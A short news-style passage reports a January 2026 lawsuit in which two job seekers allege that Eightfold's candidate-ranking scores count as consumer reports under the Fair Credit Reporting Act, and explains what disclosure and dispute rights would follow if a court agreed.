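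In another lawsuit, filed in January 2026, two job seekers are trying to open a hiring model without having to show that it disadvantaged any group. They sued Eightfold, whose software ranks candidates for employers. They allege that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit files and background checks, and that Eightfold ignored the act's requirements. If a court agreed, an employer would have to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute mistakes.
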